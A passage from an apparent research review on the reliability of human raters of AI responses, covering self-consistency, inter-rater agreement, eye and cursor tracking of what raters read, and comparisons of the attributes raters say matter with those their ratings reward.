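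A study should therefore report reliability for the number of raters behind each judgement it uses. If only one person rated each pair, the reliability of an average is irrelevant. Under Koo and Li's guideline, as described in *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*, an ICC below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 is good and anything higher is excellent. By this standard, the middle row of the table shows poor reliability for a single rater and good reliability for the average of nine. Under the guideline, researchers should also state whether the ICC is for one rating or an average, whether it measures consistency or absolute agreement, and how uncertain it is.

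Comparing a new rater or an automated judge with an average of people can be similarly misleading. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), which compared automated judges with the average of two experts, warns that a judge can agree with an average more than two individuals agree with each other, even if the judge is no better than they are. For example, if any two raters' scores correlate at 0.40, a tenth rater of the same quality will correlate at √(0.40 × 0.86) ≈ 0.59 with the average of the other nine. To find out whether a judge is as good as a person, researchers should compare both with the same average, calculated without that person's scores.

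### The same rater on another occasion

Researchers seldom measure self-consistency. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language technology that found only 56 that reported it. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie and colleagues, 2025), people repeated four kinds of language-labelling task and gave a different answer about 25% of the time.

People who compare the same AI responses twice may not prefer the same one each time. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. They rated one answer much better or slightly better, or the two about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of the pairs. The figure was 73.9% (34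 of 46) where they had first rated one answer much better, and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had rated it slightly better.

With only 75 repeats, the true overall rate could be from about 57% to 77%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be chance. Slight preferences may still contain some information. About 18% of the study's judgements were ties, so someone who answered at random but called ties at that rate would prefer the same answer again only 41% of the time. The raters were judging answers to their own questions, so the inconsistency can't come from guessing what someone else would want.

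The time between the two judgements can affect how consistent raters appear. Qiu and colleagues' raters saw each repeat at least 12 items after the original, which was perhaps ten minutes later, since both rounds took about an hour in total. They may have remembered their first rating, which could make them look more consistent than they are. Raters remember less after three days, but much longer intervals give them time to change their minds. Harvey and colleagues note that there is no agreed interval. In *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients* (2018), Qin, Nelson and colleagues also found no consensus about which ICC formula to use for repeated patient questionnaires. A study should report both the interval and the formula.

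Repeats need not take much of the raters' time. If the true rate is around 68%, about 84 independent repeats will estimate it to within ten percentage points either way, and about 330 will estimate it to within five. For answers as long as the ibuprofen pair, 84 repeats take about seven hours of reading in total. If 28 raters each repeat three pairs, that is about 16 minutes per rater.

### How accurate a consistent rater is

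Under strong assumptions, self-consistency gives an estimate of accuracy. Suppose one response in every pair really is better, there are no ties, and a rater picks the better one with the same probability p each time, with independent errors. The rater makes the same choice twice either by being right both times or by being wrong both times:

self-consistency = p² + (1 − p)²

If a rater's self-consistency is 68%, the probability that the rater is right is p = (1 + √(2 × 0.68 − 1)) / 2 = 0.8. If three such raters vote, the probability that all three or exactly two are right is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, so the majority is right about 90% of the time. With nine raters, the majority is right 98% of the time.

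Self-consistency doesn't guarantee that a panel of unreliable raters will be reliable, because the equation has a second solution, p = 0.2. A rater who picks the worse response 80% of the time is just as self-consistent as one who picks the better response 80% of the time, but a majority of three raters who pick the worse response that often is right only 10% of the time. Hardly anyone is that bad at everything, but raters who all overlook the same attribute can be that bad at the pairs where that attribute matters most.

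The table compares three groups of raters with the same levels of agreement and self-consistency. The first group fits the assumptions above. In the second, all the raters overlook the decisive difference in a quarter of the pairs. They pick the better response only 20% of the time in those pairs, compared with 80% in the others. In the third, the better response is obvious in 36% of pairs and all the raters guess in the rest.

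| | Same accuracy on every pair | Shared blind spot | Obvious pairs and guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Agreement between raters | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| One rater is right | 80% | 65% | 68% |
| Majority of three is right | 90% | 70% | 68% |
| Majority of nine is right | 98% | 74% | 68% |

Adding raters can't raise the second group above 75% and doesn't help the third. On pairs inside the blind spot, it makes the result worse. With the weights invented for the ibuprofen answers, a rater who overlooks accuracy has a 29% chance of choosing the more accurate answer, A. The chance that a majority chooses A falls to 20% with three such raters and 9% with nine.

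Tiwari's study has an extreme example of consistency without accuracy, though the judges were language models rather than people. Two models scored each of the 300 answers three times. One gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers and the other for 92.3%, but their scores correlated with the human average at only 0.275 and 0.340.

Raters can miss differences because of their instructions as well as through careless reading. Harvey and colleagues point out that people may agree because they all followed an ambiguous instruction in the same way. Repeating the ratings will not reveal this, so detecting it requires outside evidence, such as a planted difference, an expert's judgement, or a record of which passages the raters read.

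### Why raters disagree

Low agreement is easier to notice than a shared blind spot but harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues looked for its causes in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They selected pairs where raters preferred different responses and at least one rater felt strongly, which made up 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then read 50 of these pairs from each dataset and recorded every likely cause of the disagreement.

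Length and level of detail were the most common source of disagreement, contributing to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32% respectively, and prompts that could reasonably mean different things contributed to 20% and 22%. Mistakes in a response, which some raters may have missed or taken less seriously, contributed to 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than from rating errors.

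That is plausible, but their method can't establish it, because they inferred the causes from the responses and the ratings, and raters can make the same choice for different reasons. They also didn't check whether raters would repeat their choices. If a rater prefers the longer answer but no longer does three days later, the first choice is closer to random variation than to a real preference.

Harvey and colleagues sort the problems into five sources, and most of them could arise with the ibuprofen answers:

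- **Error.** The rater did not follow the instructions, perhaps because they were tired or relied on a shortcut.
- **Ambiguity.** The instructions don't settle the matter, for example because they ask for the "more helpful" answer without saying how much accuracy counts.
- **Impossibility.** The material doesn't contain enough information. If the question doesn't name the blood-pressure medicine, raters may be unable to tell which advice applies.
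- **Subjectivity.** The verdict depends on the rater's own values or tastes, such as how friendly a medical answer should be.
- **Identity.** The wrong kind of rater gave the verdict, as when an AI system fills in a survey meant to find out what people prefer.

Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated widespread disagreement as carelessness and refused to pay large numbers of raters. Withholding pay doesn't fix unclear instructions, and some disagreement doesn't need fixing. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the different views can't all be right.

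### Telling the causes apart

The most useful first step is to measure self-consistency and agreement on the same pairs. For any pair, let each rater have some fixed probability of choosing A. Then, averaged over the raters:

self-consistency − agreement = 2 × (variance of that probability between raters)

If raters differ only through random carelessness, they all have the same probability of choosing A, and the gap between self-consistency and agreement is zero. If half of them always choose the longer answer and half always choose the shorter one, self-consistency is 100%, agreement is about 50%, and the gap is at its widest. Most groups will fall between these extremes. For example, if half the raters choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 50% of the time, self-consistency is 66% and agreement is 58%.

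Raters in Qiu and colleagues' study scored how similar two texts were in meaning. Two different raters were within one point of each other 81.5% of the time, whereas the same rater was within one point of their earlier rating in all 24 repeats. This suggests that the raters had stable but different ideas of what makes two texts similar in meaning, although 24 repeats are few and the raters may have remembered their earlier ratings.

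Two raters can disagree consistently because they read the instructions differently or because one knows some pharmacology that the other doesn't, not only because their tastes differ. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) found a way to separate mistakes from defensible differences by having raters review the reasons for their answers. For each of 500 pairs of statements, four people judged whether one statement followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each answer in a sentence. At least a month later, they saw everyone's explanations, including their own, without names and said whether each one made sense.

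The raters stood by 89% of their own explanations when they saw them again. One explanation that a rater rejected was for an item saying that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each. The rater had originally judged that they could therefore cost as much as $5, apparently mistaking cents for dollars. Alpha was 0.35 for the original answers and 0.50 after the researchers removed those that raters no longer stood by. It reached 0.69 when they kept only the answers that most of the other raters accepted, but part of this last rise was inevitable, because removing unpopular answers increases agreement. Even then, some items had more than one acceptable answer.

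The same procedure could work for AI responses, though reviewing two 600-word answers takes far longer than reviewing two sentences. A rater who preferred answer B about ibuprofen might withdraw that choice after reading a colleague's note about the warning in answer A, which would suggest that the rater had missed the warning. If a rater had seen the warning and still preferred B, researchers would need to ask whether the rater believed B's statement or cared more about its formatting.

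A quicker addition is to ask raters how confident they are. In *Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze*, Alacam, Hoeken and colleagues (2025) found that confidence ratings help separate differences of opinion from uncertainty. Two raters who disagree confidently probably have different standards or beliefs, while two who are unsure may both be guessing. However, these ratings won't reveal when a rater is confident about something false.

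These measurements suggest different tests for each cause:

| Suspected cause | What to expect when the same rater repeats the pair | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness or fatigue | The choice often changes | Allow more time and see whether self-consistency rises |
| Unclear criteria | The rater often repeats their own interpretation | Clarify the instructions for a random half of new raters and compare agreement |
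| Missing information | The choice often changes, with low confidence | Supply the missing facts and see whether the choices converge |
| Different knowledge | The choice is usually stable | Give raters a reliable reference source |
| Different tastes | The choice is usually stable | Ask about each attribute separately and see whether raters agree on the facts but not on the overall choice |

The test for unclear criteria needs care, because instructions can make raters agree without reflecting what they prefer. If a researcher tells raters to choose the shorter answer whenever they are unsure, agreement will rise even if the raters and the people who will use the chatbot would rather have the longer one. Clarifying the criteria helps when raters are applying the researcher's standard, but in a study of what people like, it can remove the differences the study was meant to measure.

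## Recording what raters read and what they skip

If all the raters miss the same passage, they may still agree with each other and make the same choices when asked again, but a recording of what they read can reveal the omission. Researchers call it visual non-attendance when a person never looks at the information about an attribute. The two main ways to detect it are tracking people's eyes and blurring the text so that they have to uncover it with the cursor.

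### Eye tracking

The eye sees only about one percent of its field of vision sharply, so readers have to keep moving it. *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making* (Wedel, Pieters and van der Lans, 2022) describes this movement as a series of fixations, which are pauses of roughly 100 to 400 milliseconds in which the eye takes in detail, and saccades, the fast jumps between them. Eye trackers usually shine infrared light at the eye and film the reflections. Participants first look at a few known points on the screen so the software can convert later reflections into screen positions.

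Common eye trackers record gaze position 50 or 60 times a second, to within about half a degree. For someone sitting 65 cm from the screen, half a degree is about 6 mm, roughly the height of a line of text, so a small error can place a fixation on the wrong line.

Webcams are cheaper but much less precise. *MouseView.js* (Anwyl-Irvine, Armstrong and Dalmaijer, 2021) cites a typical error of about 17% of screen size under good conditions, and two online studies in which more than 60% of participants failed calibration. On a screen 30 cm high, a 17% error is about 5 cm, or eight lines of text. A webcam may show which of two side-by-side responses a rater is looking at, but not which sentence.

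### Uncovering blurred text with the cursor

A cheaper substitute for eye tracking needs only a mouse. Software blurs all the text except a small window around the cursor, so people have to move the cursor along the words to read them. In *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)*, Wilcox, Ding and colleagues (2024) found that reading times measured this way correlate well with eye-tracking data for the same texts. Readers can still skip words and go back. Sometimes they stop at individual words, and at other times they sweep along the line and slow down where the text is difficult.

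DiLi Lab offers free code for running such reading experiments, and MouseView.js, also free, can blur any web page. However, Anwyl-Irvine and colleagues tested MouseView.js on pairs of pictures, and its default window is 5% of the screen's width. On a screen 1,920 pixels wide, that is 96 pixels, enough to show about four lines of ordinary text. Researchers who need to know which sentence a rater read should use a smaller window.

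### From a recording to measures

Both methods produce a long list of positions and times, which the researcher turns into measures in much the same way.

1. Mark the regions. The smallest useful region is a word, and words can be grouped into sentences, paragraphs and whole responses. Researchers used to draw regions by hand, but Hienert and Krämer (2026), in *EyeLiveMetrics*, present a browser plugin that matches eye positions to words and paragraphs automatically. If one statement decides which response is better, mark it before looking at the data.

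2. Set a minimum duration, so that words the cursor merely crosses don't count as read. A common rule for blurred text drops visits to a word that last less than 160 milliseconds or more than four seconds.

3. Calculate coverage, the share of words that a rater looked at or uncovered for at least the minimum time.

4. Count re-reading, meaning returns to a region after leaving it. *Déjà Vu?* is a reason for care here.

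5. Write down the path between regions. A rater who reads the question, then answer A, then answer B makes two moves. Going back to A adds a third move and creates a loop between the answers.

People re-read faster, with fewer and shorter fixations (*Déjà Vu?*, 2025), so a minimum fixation duration that suits the first reading will miss some of the second. It also helps to record first-pass time separately, as *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (2025) does. Otherwise, someone who read a word slowly once may look the same as someone who came back to it.

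### What raters skipped in PreferRead

The most detailed evidence on how raters read AI responses comes from PreferRead, a dataset collected with blurred text and described in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 300 native English speakers online and paid each $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons. Raters judged which response was more helpful in 1,000 pairs from an existing collection, with three raters per pair. The average item had 356 words: 84 in the prompt, 142 in the chosen response and 130 in the rejected one.

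Raters skipped 21.7 words on average in the rejected response and 15.6 in the chosen one, mostly near the end. De Langis and colleagues suggest that raters often recognise the worse response early and stop reading it. But raters could also prefer a response partly because they read more of it. Fixed pay per session also gave them a reason to hurry.

The skipping figures are hard to interpret on their own because the paper doesn't define a skipped word. Average coverage of the responses was 55%, which would leave about 60 words uncovered in each, far more than the 15 or 22 counted as skipped. So some uncovered words must not have counted as skipped. The difference between chosen and rejected responses is more informative than either count.

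Raters re-read at least one section in 54% of comparisons. They returned to the chosen response in 38.4% of cases, to the prompt in 26.1% and to the rejected response in 25.4%. When they re-read anything, they usually returned to the chosen response last (74.0%), perhaps as a final check. Most people re-read in some of their ten comparisons and not in others, so sorting them into careful and careless readers would be a mistake, as it would be for the people who read Spinks and Mortimer's tables of medicines.

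Agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.25. Raters who agreed re-read more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two responses more often. Raters who disagreed also made slightly more moves between sections (2.56 compared with 2.42) and read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word compared with 315). These differences are small. The difference in moves, for example, is about one extra move in every seven comparisons.

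They also don't show that re-reading improves a judgement or that going back and forth makes it worse. A difficult pair could cause both the hesitation and the disagreement. De Langis and colleagues suggest flagging raters who re-read repeatedly as possibly having low confidence. That seems reasonable as long as nobody treats the flag as a mark of poor work. A rater who notices that the ibuprofen answers contradict each other, for example, should go back and forth between them.

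### Why equal coverage says little about accuracy

Coverage was almost the same among raters who agreed (58%) and raters who disagreed (57%). De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the quality of ratings. The result suggests that a simple cutoff, such as discarding raters below 50% coverage, would do little to improve agreement. It is much weaker evidence about whether skimming makes raters choose the wrong response.

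Suppose half the raters of the ibuprofen answers read to the end and half stop early. With the weights invented for the example, raters who read to the end choose the more accurate answer, A, 75% of the time, and the others choose it 29% of the time. We can then work out how often two raters agree:

| Pair of raters | Share of all pairs | How often they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Both read to the end | 25% | 63% |
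| One reads to the end | 50% | 39% |
| Both stop early | 25% | 59% |

In the pairs that agree, 51% of raters have read to the end, compared with 49% in the pairs that disagree. If reading to the end adds 20 percentage points to a rater's coverage, average coverage will differ between the two groups by less than half a percentage point. Reading the last part determines which answer most raters prefer, but a comparison like the one in PreferRead would barely show this effect.

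Average coverage also doesn't show which words people read. Two raters can both cover 57% of a response, one by reading about 85% of the words in the first two-thirds and the other by skimming the whole text. If there is an error near the end, this difference matters more than total coverage, because the first rater never reaches the error.

### How much skipping is normal

People don't look directly at every word even when they read properly, so coverage of 55% is not as poor as it sounds. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used a laboratory eye tracker to record 24 people, all with at least a master's degree, as they judged AI responses. The study used 360 prompts with two responses each, and the responses averaged only 58 words. Each participant judged the responses to 30 prompts and could decline up to 15 others that they felt unqualified to judge. They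 read the two responses one at a time, then chose between them.

The researchers matched each fixation to the nearest word. If a fixation seemed to jump to another line while still moving right, they moved it back to the previous line, because the reader had probably not changed lines. Even with this correction, participants' eyes never rested on about 51% of the words. Some of this may be measurement error, but most of it is probably ordinary reading. The texts were short, the participants were well educated and read in a laboratory, and people can often take in short or predictable words without looking straight at them. The similar figure in PreferRead is therefore weak evidence of skimming, although readers don't skip words with a cursor in quite the same way as with their eyes.

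Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also found that people spent longer per word on responses labeled "rejected", by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The labels came from rankings by the volunteers who built the original collection, and the participants' own choices matched those rankings only 58% of the time. The result may mean that responses other people rank low are harder to read, but it doesn't show how people read a response they are about to reject themselves.

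### Reading in something closer to ordinary use

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, collected 1,336 tasks from 59 crowd workers, who chose topics they wanted to know about and asked a chatbot at least three questions on each. The workers compared two responses side by side in 695 tasks and rated one response at a time in the rest. A website showed the text unblurred and recorded the cursor's position and a webcam-based estimate of gaze about every tenth of a second.

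People reached the end of short responses quickly and then reread them, but they spent more of their time on the early part of longer ones. Reading behavior varied a lot, and some people barely read the response at all. The cursor followed the eyes closely only when responses were long enough to need scrolling.

This suggests an easy check for long answers. A website can record how far each rater scrolls, with no need to blur any text. If the end of an answer never appeared on the screen, the rater cannot have read it, though raters may also skip text that did appear.

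Chang and colleagues also tested whether the recordings could be used to predict which response a person prefers. Models that used only the text predicted the preference about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model that used the cursor and gaze recordings reached 64%. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers selected the 50 most useful measures using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested the model on. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%. The recordings contain some information about preferences, but far too little to replace asking people.

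People in this study tended to spend more time on the response they liked. This seems to contradict the laboratory result, but the two results rely on different measures and labels. Total time increases when someone reads further, whereas difficult text raises the time per word. The labels differ because Chang's participants gave their own preferences. A rating study should report coverage and time per word separately, because total time combines them.

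### Looking and attending

Wedel and colleagues consider eye movements a valid measure of attention in most everyday decisions, but warn that inferences about higher mental states usually need extra controls and assumptions. Deciding whether a rater used a passage to choose between responses requires this kind of inference, and a researcher can wrongly conclude either that the rater used the passage or that they didn't.

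A rater can look at a passage without using it. They may run their eyes along the lines while thinking about something else, or read the warning in answer A, doubt it and leave it out of the decision. Long looks are also ambiguous. Wedel and colleagues point out that when people keep looking at the option they end up choosing, they may be checking a decision, still forming a preference, or coming to like the option because they are looking at it.

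A rater can also judge an attribute without reading the passage that matters most for it. A pharmacist who reads in B's summary that ibuprofen is safe with the medicine can tell that B is probably wrong without reading B's later statement. Raters can see that one answer is longer without uncovering any words, because blurred text still has a visible length.

In a table, skipped information is easier to interpret because each attribute has its own place. Selivanova and Krabbe (2018), in *Eye tracking to explore attendance in health-state descriptions*, could draw one region around each of five health attributes and check whether any of their 10 participants ignored one (none did, by their definition). In prose, a skipped passage is not a skipped attribute. What it means depends on where the attribute can be judged:

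| Attribute | Where a rater can judge it in the ibuprofen answers | What skipping the last 100 words of each answer means |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mainly the two statements about regular use | The rater probably missed the decisive difference |
| Completeness | The whole of both answers | The rater may have judged from the headings or the first part |
| Clarity | Headings, summary and any few paragraphs | The rater probably saw enough |
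| Brevity | The visible length | Nothing |
| Tone | Almost any few sentences | Very little |

Reading records are therefore most useful for attributes that depend on a few identifiable sentences. A rater who reads only 30% of the words may still have read enough to judge tone or clarity.

### Applying this to the ibuprofen answers

Suppose the warning in answer A is 20 words long and starts at word 550, and B's contrary statement is just as long and in a similar place. The researcher marks both as regions. A reasonable starting rule, to be checked in a pilot, is to count a statement as read when a rater uncovers at least five of its words. A rater who uncovers 55% of words will uncover about 11 of the 20, and will uncover fewer than five only about 0.2% of the time if each word has an independent 55% chance. Relying on a single word such as "raise" would be a mistake, because the same rater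 will miss any particular word 45% of the time.

The recording then narrows down what the rater could have known:

| What the rater uncovered | What this suggests | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Neither statement | The rater did not compare the two statements | Whether they judged accuracy from something earlier |
| Only A's warning | The rater knew of the risk but may not have known that B denies it | Whether they counted the warning as accuracy or as extra detail |
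| Only B's statement | The rater saw the reassurance without the warning | Whether they believed it |
| Both statements | The rater had what they needed to notice the conflict | Whether they noticed it, cared about it and judged it correctly |

A recording of what raters read can often identify those who didn't see the decisive difference, but it can't distinguish raters who saw it and disregarded it from those who gave it little weight or believed the wrong answer. If a rater goes directly from one of the conflicting statements to the other, that is a good sign they noticed the conflict, but a rater can also notice it from memory, without going back.

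Even if raters who uncovered both statements choose A much more often, reading the statements may not be the whole reason. People who read to the end may also know more about medicines or take more care generally. The pilot described earlier partly avoids this problem by planting differences at the start, middle and end of the text. If the researcher assigns versions to raters at random, the raters' knowledge and care should be about equal across the versions.

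PreferRead doesn't show how many raters would reach word 550, because it excluded the longest tenth of items and the longest remaining response had 338 words. Skipping could well be worse in a 600-word answer, since fewer raters in PreferRead read the ends of responses and Chang's participants concentrated on the early part of long ones. But that is an extrapolation, and a study with long answers should measure it.

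Blurring also changes how people read. At PreferRead's pace of roughly 325 milliseconds per word, the question and both answers would take 6.8 minutes to read, compared with 5.2 minutes at the ordinary reading speed assumed earlier. *Attention Allocation for Dysphoric Information in Adults with Depression Symptoms*, which used a cursor window with pictures, doubled the viewing time to 20 seconds because people needed longer to get around the screen. In the PreferRead pilot, 20 of 68 people commented on the method. Seven complained, mainly that it slowed them down, while eight liked it, some because the small window helped them focus.

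Blurring the text could make raters skip more or less than usual. The extra effort may make them give up sooner, and blur makes it harder to scan ahead for an important statement or compare two passages. But raters who can see only a few words at a time may also read those words more carefully. Raters who uncover most of a blurred response may therefore still not read ordinary text to the end.

The best check is to randomly assign raters to see the same pairs with or without blur, and compare their choices. If 75% choose A in ordinary text and 65% choose it under blur, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level requires about 330 independent ratings in each group. Researchers who can't collect that many ratings could use blur on a small sample to find out which passages raters tend to skip, and collect the ratings they will use in ordinary text with scrolling recorded.

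## Asking raters what mattered and checking it against their ratings

When a rater has read both statements about regular ibuprofen use and still prefers answer B, the obvious way to find out why is to ask. Researchers who run choice experiments have done this for about twenty years. When people say they ignored an attribute, these researchers call it stated non-attendance. But people can only report what they are aware of, so a rater who never reached the warning in answer A may sincerely say that accuracy mattered most.

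### What to ask, and when

Researchers can easily ask people before the task what matters to them, but most people say that most things are important. PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot conversations from late 2023, is typical. Its participants rated the importance of several attributes from 0 to 100, and the averages were 90 for helpfulness, 89 for factuality and 87 for fluency. Researchers can partly correct for this by subtracting each person's own average, which leaves their relative priorities. They could also ask people to divide 100 points between the attributes, so that giving more to one means giving less to another.

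Researchers can ask people what they ignored either after each choice or at the end of the session. *What are the consequences of ignoring attributes in choice experiments?* (Colombo, Hanley and Christie, 2011) describes two studies that compared these timings. In one, by Scarpa and colleagues, asking after each choice made the estimates of what people would pay more precise. In the other, by Meyerhoff and Liebe, the estimates hardly changed.

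Asking raters what mattered after each comparison seems more useful for AI responses, because accuracy may decide one pair and be irrelevant to the next, such as two birthday poems. But raters can infer from the question what the researcher is interested in, and may then read the next pair differently. Asking only after the last comparison, with the pairs in random order, avoids this.

### Always, sometimes or never

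Early checks suggested that people's reports of which attributes they ignored were unreliable. Colombo and colleagues describe a Swedish choice experiment on environmental policy in which about half the participants said they had ignored at least one attribute. The attributes they said they had ignored often influenced their choices about as much as they influenced other participants' choices.

Colombo and colleagues suspected that the yes-or-no question was at fault, because someone who considered an attribute in two choices out of five can't answer it accurately. In their own experiment, they analyzed responses from 441 of the 618 people who attended workshops. Each person chose five times between two plans for protecting British habitats and a baseline with no further funding. The plans had seven environmental attributes and a cost in extra tax. Afterwards, people said whether they had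 always, sometimes or never considered each attribute.

"Sometimes" was the most common answer for five of the eight attributes. 34% of respondents said they always considered the cost, compared with 63% for the protection of well-known species. For each attribute, at most 15% said they never considered it.

The researchers then estimated separate weights for attributes that people said they always, sometimes or never considered. The "sometimes" attributes had smaller weights than the "always" ones, and the weights for "never" were statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers pooled "sometimes" with "never", as a yes-or-no question might have done, most of the supposedly ignored attributes had an effect. The wording of the question alone could therefore make honest people seem to misreport what they ignored.

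This is good evidence for offering the middle answer, but weaker evidence that people who answer "never" give the attribute no weight at all. At most about 66 people answered "never" for any attribute, and each made only five choices, so the study could easily have missed a small weight. Participants also had much more preparation than most raters get, because the workshops lasted two hours and included a documentary film.

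### Why people ignore an attribute, and who admits it

Researchers often respond to a "never" by setting that person's weight for the attribute to zero. Alemu and colleagues (2013), in *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in Choice Experiments*, asked people why they had ignored an attribute and concluded that this standard treatment is inappropriate. They found three kinds of reason:

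- **The attribute made no difference to them.** This is a real preference, and dropping these people from the estimate of an attribute's value can bias it.
- **They wanted to simplify the choice.** These people had not completely ignored the attribute, so their choices still contain information about it, though the researchers gave those choices less weight.
- **They objected to something about the question.** Such protests reveal essentially nothing about what a person values.

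Raters comparing the ibuprofen answers could ignore a difference for any of these three reasons. One rater may not care how friendly medical advice is. Another may skip the accuracy check to save time, and a third may refuse to judge accuracy because they think only a pharmacist should. The second and third raters would both say they ignored accuracy, but only the second might do better with more time.

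Answers also vary with how researchers reach people. In *Mode and Frame Matter*, Watson, Porteous and colleagues (2019) gave four groups of about 1,000 people the same choice experiment about British pharmacies, with eight attributes and eight choices per person.

| How people took part | Said they considered every attribute | Average time for the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Interview at home | 64% | 21.7 minutes |
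| Mail | 51% | 21.3 minutes |
| First internet panel | 75% | 15.8 minutes |
| Second internet panel | 74% | 15.7 minutes |

Watson and colleagues expected the least non-attendance in the interviews, because trained interviewers keep people engaged. Instead, the internet panels reported the most complete attention and finished soonest. Panel members may be practised at surveys. But people who said they had considered everything also skipped a follow-up question about what they had ignored, so some may have said so to finish sooner. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, because the groups differed in who took part as well as in how they took part. Studies of AI responses often recruit online, and I would not give much weight to a rater's claim to have considered everything without another check.

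### How well people know their own reasons

Psychologists have long compared people's stated reasons with their judgements. In a typical study, a person judges many cases that vary in several respects and says how much they think each respect counted. The researcher then estimates from the judgements how much each one actually counted. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* summarizes this work on self-insight. Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971), like later researchers, found that the stated and estimated weights match only partly, and that how well they match depends on how researchers measure them.

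Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have limited access to the causes of their own judgements, so when asked for reasons they give a plausible theory of what should have mattered. Their answer is correct if the theory is, but it misses any influence they would not think of. For example, a rater might say they chose answer B because it was clear and accurate, with no obvious way of knowing that its headings made it seem more accurate.

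### Estimating weights from ratings

To check what raters say, researchers can estimate the weights from the ratings themselves. The basic tool is a regression of ratings on measured features of the responses:

rating = average for this rater and prompt + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + error

Each x is a feature, such as length, and each w is the difference in rating points associated with a one-unit difference in that feature when the other features stay the same. The first term limits the comparison to responses to the same prompt. Suppose a simple question gets answers of 100 and 200 words, rated 60 and 70, and a hard one gets answers of 300 and 400 words, rated 40 and 50. A regression that ignores the prompts would give length a weight of minus six points per 100 words, even though the longer answer to each question was rated ten points higher.

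When raters choose between two responses instead of scoring them, researchers use the differences between the responses as inputs to a logistic regression. Either way, the weights are associations. If longer answers tend to be more complete, and the regression has no measure of completeness, the weight on length will include some of the effect of completeness.

### What people rewarded in PRISM

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu used this method on PRISM, which has both stated priorities and ratings from the same people. They analysed ratings by 1,396 participants living in 35 countries, covering 29,347 responses from 21 models. Each conversation began with a prompt that up to four models answered, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. Participants then said how well their favourite answer did on seven attributes and how much each attribute mattered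 in choosing it.

The researchers computed twelve features from the text. Seven were meant to correspond to attributes in the survey and five were things the survey had not mentioned. They also allowed for which model wrote a response and where it appeared on the screen. These were some of the results:

| Feature | How the researchers measured it | Related survey attribute | Rating points per standard deviation |
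|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of words, on a log scale | None | +5.56 |
| Relevance | Computed similarity in meaning to the prompt | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | Number of lines with them | None | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Absence of defects such as a cut-off ending | Fluency | +1.58 |
| Caution | Number of phrases such as "be careful" | Safety | +0.05 |
| Refusal | Number of phrases such as "as an AI" | None | −2.14 |

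Length had the largest weight, although nobody had asked participants about it. But the typical response had only 57 words, and a length limit cut off about 13% of responses mid-sentence, so a longer response was often just a more complete one. The result doesn't mean that people would prefer a 900-word answer about ibuprofen to a 600-word one. The twelve features explain a modest part of the variation in ratings within conversations: the model and screen position accounted for 19.5% of it, and adding all the features raised this to 25.6%.

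Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who said an attribute was important gave more weight to it. They let each weight depend on the person's stated importance:

weight = w + g × stated importance

If people reward what they say they value, g should be positive. Its average over the seven attributes was 0.09 points with a standard error of 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. This result doesn't necessarily mean that people ignore the attributes they claim to care about or don't know what they want.

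That conclusion depended on the measures. The researchers repeated the test, this time measuring each attribute by how strong other participants had found the response's model on that attribute. Their regression included both kinds of measure and a third that combined all twelve text features. The average g was 0.85 (standard error 0.23) for other people's perceptions and 0.00 (0.09) for the original text measures. For example, people who gave relatively high priority to safety tended to give higher ratings to models that others found safe.

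General quality probably doesn't explain all of this. When the researchers matched each priority with perceptions of a different attribute, the effect disappeared (−0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct matches in a similar regression). But the perceptions describe models rather than individual responses, and they come only from responses that people had picked as the best. They are also averages over many people, so they are less noisy than a measure of a single text. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that perception made the difference, and the effect is small, at 0.85 points on a 100-point scale.

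### A poor measure can make an attribute look ignored

The weight on caution phrases shows the problem best. It was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.16, so the phrases themselves made little difference on average. But counting them is a bad way to measure safety. The list includes the word "safely", so an answer saying you can safely take ibuprofen every day would score higher than one saying regular use can raise your blood pressure. In PRISM, the number of caution phrases had almost no association with how safe participants thought a response was.

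Under simple assumptions, we can work out how much a poor measure hides. If a feature is related to ratings only through the attribute it is meant to measure, then:

estimated weight ≈ true weight × correlation between the feature and the attribute

Suppose raters give a response five more points for each standard deviation increase in safety, and the number of caution phrases has a correlation of 0.02 with safety. The estimated weight on caution phrases will be about 0.1 points, less than its standard error, even though safety matters to raters nearly as much as length. With a correlation of 0.5, the estimate would be 2.5 points, which would be easy to detect.

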